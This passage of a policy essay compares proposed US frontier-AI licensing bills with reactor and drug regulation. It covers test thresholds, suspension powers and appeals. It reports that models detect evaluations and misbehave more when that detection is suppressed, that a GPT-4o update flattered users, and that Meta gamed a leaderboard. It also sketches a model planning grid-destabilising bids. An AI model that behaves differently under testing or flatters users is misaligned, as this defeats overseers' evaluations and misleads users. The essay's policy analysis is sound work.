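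The critics are right, though, that the test considers only one kind of harm. The NRC is held responsible for a reactor accident but not for deaths from coal smoke that a new reactor would have prevented. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate. Its staff therefore had good reason to keep asking for more studies.

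Congress and the president have since tried to correct this. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Trump's order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), an amendment proposed by senators of both parties, has sections on nuclear hearing procedures and deadlines.

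An AI agency would have the same reason for excessive caution. It would get the blame if an approved model helped somebody make a pathogen, but nobody could name the patients whom a delayed model would have helped. Deadlines counteract this only if the agency has enough funding to meet them. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA now aims to decide a standard new-drug application within 10 months of accepting it. Still, Sexton warns that agencies like the FDA can take years to act, citing a sunscreen ingredient that Americans got in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

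### What current AI proposals would require

The table compares six proposals. A training operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, that a computer performs while training a model.

| Proposal | Trigger | Test | Who decides | Burden of proof | Sanction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary | Suspension for up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Agency hearing, then federal court |
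| OpenAI blueprint | "Most capable" models | Evaluation before release, with no passing score | Developer | Developer explains its decision | Penalties for breaking testing or reporting duties, but no power to block | No refusal to appeal |
| Anthropic draft | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Imminent risk on the same scale, from three listed causes | Federal court | Commerce Department | Suspension for an initial 45 days | A judge rules before any suspension |
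| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Participation in government testing, with no passing score | Energy Department | Developer supplies what testers request | At least $1 million a day, and no deployment without taking part | Ordinary lawsuits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | Whether a system has a listed trait | Congress, by listing the traits | No approval to apply for | Prohibition | Ordinary lawsuits |
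| Third Way plan | Training volume and capability | "Is this model safe to release?" | CAISI or licensed private assessors | Not specified | No release, for a limited time | Not specified |

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026). It would license the companies that assess developers rather than license the models themselves. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

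That is a broad standard, because almost any hoped-for benefit could be weighed. But the department would have 180 days to write rules for assessments, and each assessor would need an approved plan naming the benchmarks and methods it would use. These rules and plans would make the standard more specific, much as engineering rules did for "adequate protection".

Unlike reactor and drug licensing, the bill doesn't put the burden of proof on the developer. An unfavorable assessment would not by itself stop a release, and the fines for developers mostly cover failures such as not hiring an assessor, denying it access or not filing reports. The department could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill doesn't require a developer to satisfy anyone before launch. Sexton makes the same criticism. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that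 wants mandatory standards, found that no law or proposal required safety practices adequate to the risk. Sexton's own plan, written for the think tank Third Way, would require a judgment before release, but its standard, "safe to release," needs the same kind of technical rules that "adequate protection" needed, and the plan doesn't provide them.

The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend the release, development or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order must include written reasons and the conditions for lifting it. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

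However, a company could wait a long time to see a judge. The Secretary could impose a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. The company could get a hearing, but the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A claim like ABC's, that officials used a lawful power to punish speech, may not qualify. If the Secretary let the order lapse after 45 days, a court might never review it.

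The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would reduce the improvised control seen in June 2026. The bill might not have stopped the export-control letter to Anthropic, because officials could have argued that they were restricting access for a different reason, to keep the model from foreign military intelligence.

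OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the government much less power. It proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend precautions, but CAISI could not approve or block releases. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, and Congress dropped it after thalidomide. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI can keep up. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

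Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model but make that hard to do. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's name does not appear in the 37-page text (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that it had shared the draft with congressional offices (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

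A court deciding whether to suspend a model would owe no deference to the department or the assessors, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, users and the public. Critics note that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That criticism is a little unfair, since the court would already have to find an imminent risk of mass harm. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that assessors could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. The objection about standards is stronger, because the draft would also override state safety laws, leaving only Congress to update the rules.

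The draft is also narrower than the company's earlier proposal. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested exploring licenses for assessors and raised the possibility of emergency restrictions that would take effect immediately and expire after a set period unless a court upheld them. Cimino said the draft did not include everything the company wanted and called its wording on state laws "not precise enough".

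The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would make testing compulsory. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, and developers would have to hand over code, weights and training data on request. But a model could still be sold after doing badly on the tests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money and gives the department no direct regulatory authority, though the *Review* predicts that the testing will grow into active regulation. Without money for staff, the department would have trouble analyzing what it collected.

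The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit AI systems with certain traits instead of licensing them. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A list of forbidden traits can be too broad as well as too narrow. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) argues that the Act's prohibitions would cover existing systems.

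None of the three bills in the table has become law, and any that Congress hasn't passed when its session ends on January 3, 2027, will expire. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in mid-September and reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation. According to Semafor, the only bill with a chance before 2027 was one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing, but its text was not public. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also discussing a general duty of care for AI companies, combined with a power to block unsafe models. A duty of care would bring back much of the vagueness that defined tests are meant to remove.

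### How defined tests go wrong

A threshold based on computing power can go out of date within a year or two. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters (the learned numbers the model uses at each step) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. The base model for R1 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

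6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The extra training that turned this model into R1 took comparatively little computing power, so R1 used about a thirtieth of the total that would trigger the FRONTIER Act and about a third of the total that would trigger Anthropic's draft.

The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to consider such gains in efficiency when it reviews the threshold, but only lets it raise the threshold. If dangerous models become cheaper to train, the department would need Congress to lower it. Anthropic's June framework acknowledges the problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. Such a threshold would be harder to apply, because somebody would have to test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

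Models can also recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one. But when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognize tests, it misbehaved more often in some settings, according to the model's 2025 system card. AI test results are therefore less trustworthy than drug trials in an important way, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

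Developers can adapt to a test even if their models can't recognize it. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in a public ranking of chatbots. It placed second, but the version Meta released publicly ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the ranking before the launch. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

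That ranking measured popularity, not safety, but a license would give companies a stronger reason to do the same thing. An agency could keep the questions secret, test the exact version a developer plans to release, and require developers to report every attempt. Developers would still know which abilities the agency tests for and what score they need.

Defined safety tests can miss dangers they were not designed to detect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of the tests it used to decide on release measured flattery. An experienced reviewer with the power to act on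 a suspicion might have held back the update, which a checklist would have approved.

Even the listed dangers often lack agreed tests. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no settled methods for measuring loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, but four years later officials still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident.

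These problems are reasons to keep revising the tests more than reasons to return to a public-interest standard. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would also fool an agency applying a broad standard, and a developer could tune a model to please officials as easily as to pass a benchmark. A broad standard does have an advantage in dealing with dangers that the tests don't cover.

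### One new danger under three laws

Suppose a developer's model passes every required test for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Ten days after its release, university researchers find that it can plan thousands of ordinary-looking bids in an electricity market that together push the grid towards a blackout, which in winter could kill hundreds of people. The model doesn't hack anything, and a person has to direct it.

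An agency with a broad public-interest standard could suspend the model that afternoon. But the law wouldn't require it to act, so it could also decide that blackouts are a matter for energy regulators and do nothing. If it did suspend the model, the developer would not know what evidence would end the suspension, and other companies could not tell whether officials feared a blackout or disliked the developer. The standard would also have given the developer little reason to test for this particular danger before release.

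With a fixed list of tests, the developer would know exactly what its model had to pass. Because the model passed, the agency could not act against it until it added a new test, which could take seven or eight months at the pace Mark and Scher describe for major rules. The model might be obsolete by then, but anyone who wanted to use it to cause a blackout would have had months to do so.

The lists in the actual proposals have this gap. Anthropic's draft covers only bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The FRONTIER Act's longer list includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. But lawful-looking bids are probably not a cyberweapon, and a person is directing the model, so the Secretary might not be able to act under that bill either. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan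 bill* (2026) describes another approach, in which the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. That power would not settle what a model must pass before release.

A mixed design would use published tests for ordinary approvals and allow a short emergency suspension for dangers the tests missed. To suspend a model, the agency would need written evidence of a specific harm at least as serious as those on the list. A judge would review the suspension within seven days, with the agency bearing the burden of proof, and only the judge could extend it beyond 14 days. Meanwhile, the agency would propose a new test so that later developers would know about the danger.

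In the electricity example, the agency might reproduce the researchers' result in two days and suspend only the model's use for market bidding. It would publish its reasons without the details of the attack. If the developer built a filter and the agency's testers could not get around it, the agency would have to lift the suspension, even before the 14 days were up. If the testers could not reproduce the researchers' result, the agency would have no evidence to give the judge.

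A suspension also has costs. Suppose suspending the whole model costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day, and a blackout would do $10 billion in damage. A 14-day suspension would cost $280 million, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a blackout by more than 2.8 percentage points. A 45-day suspension would cost $900 million and would have to lower the chance by more than 9 points. Short suspensions are therefore easier to justify on uncertain early evidence, and a mistaken one does less harm.

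Officials and judges would still make mistakes under the mixed design. A developer could lose a week of business to a false alarm before reaching a judge. Officials could suspend the same model repeatedly on slightly different grounds, unless the law required new evidence each time, as the FRONTIER Act does for provisional orders. Judges know little about AI and might accept whatever the agency tells them. Deciding whether an unfamiliar harm is as serious as a listed one also takes judgment, so some of the vagueness would remain, although the law would limit how long officials could act on that judgment without convincing a court.

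Like other sanctions that depend on test results, a suspension also gives developers a reason not to look for unlisted dangers. It would help to require developers to report unexpected abilities promptly and to penalize concealment more heavily than the abilities themselves. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these as events such as stolen weights and loss of control, so developers wouldn't have to report merely discovering a new ability.

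If the developer had published the model's weights, a suspension would come too late under any of the three laws, so the grid operator would have to change its market rules or filter suspicious bids. The agency would have had to find the danger before publication, when it had the least information about how people would use the model.
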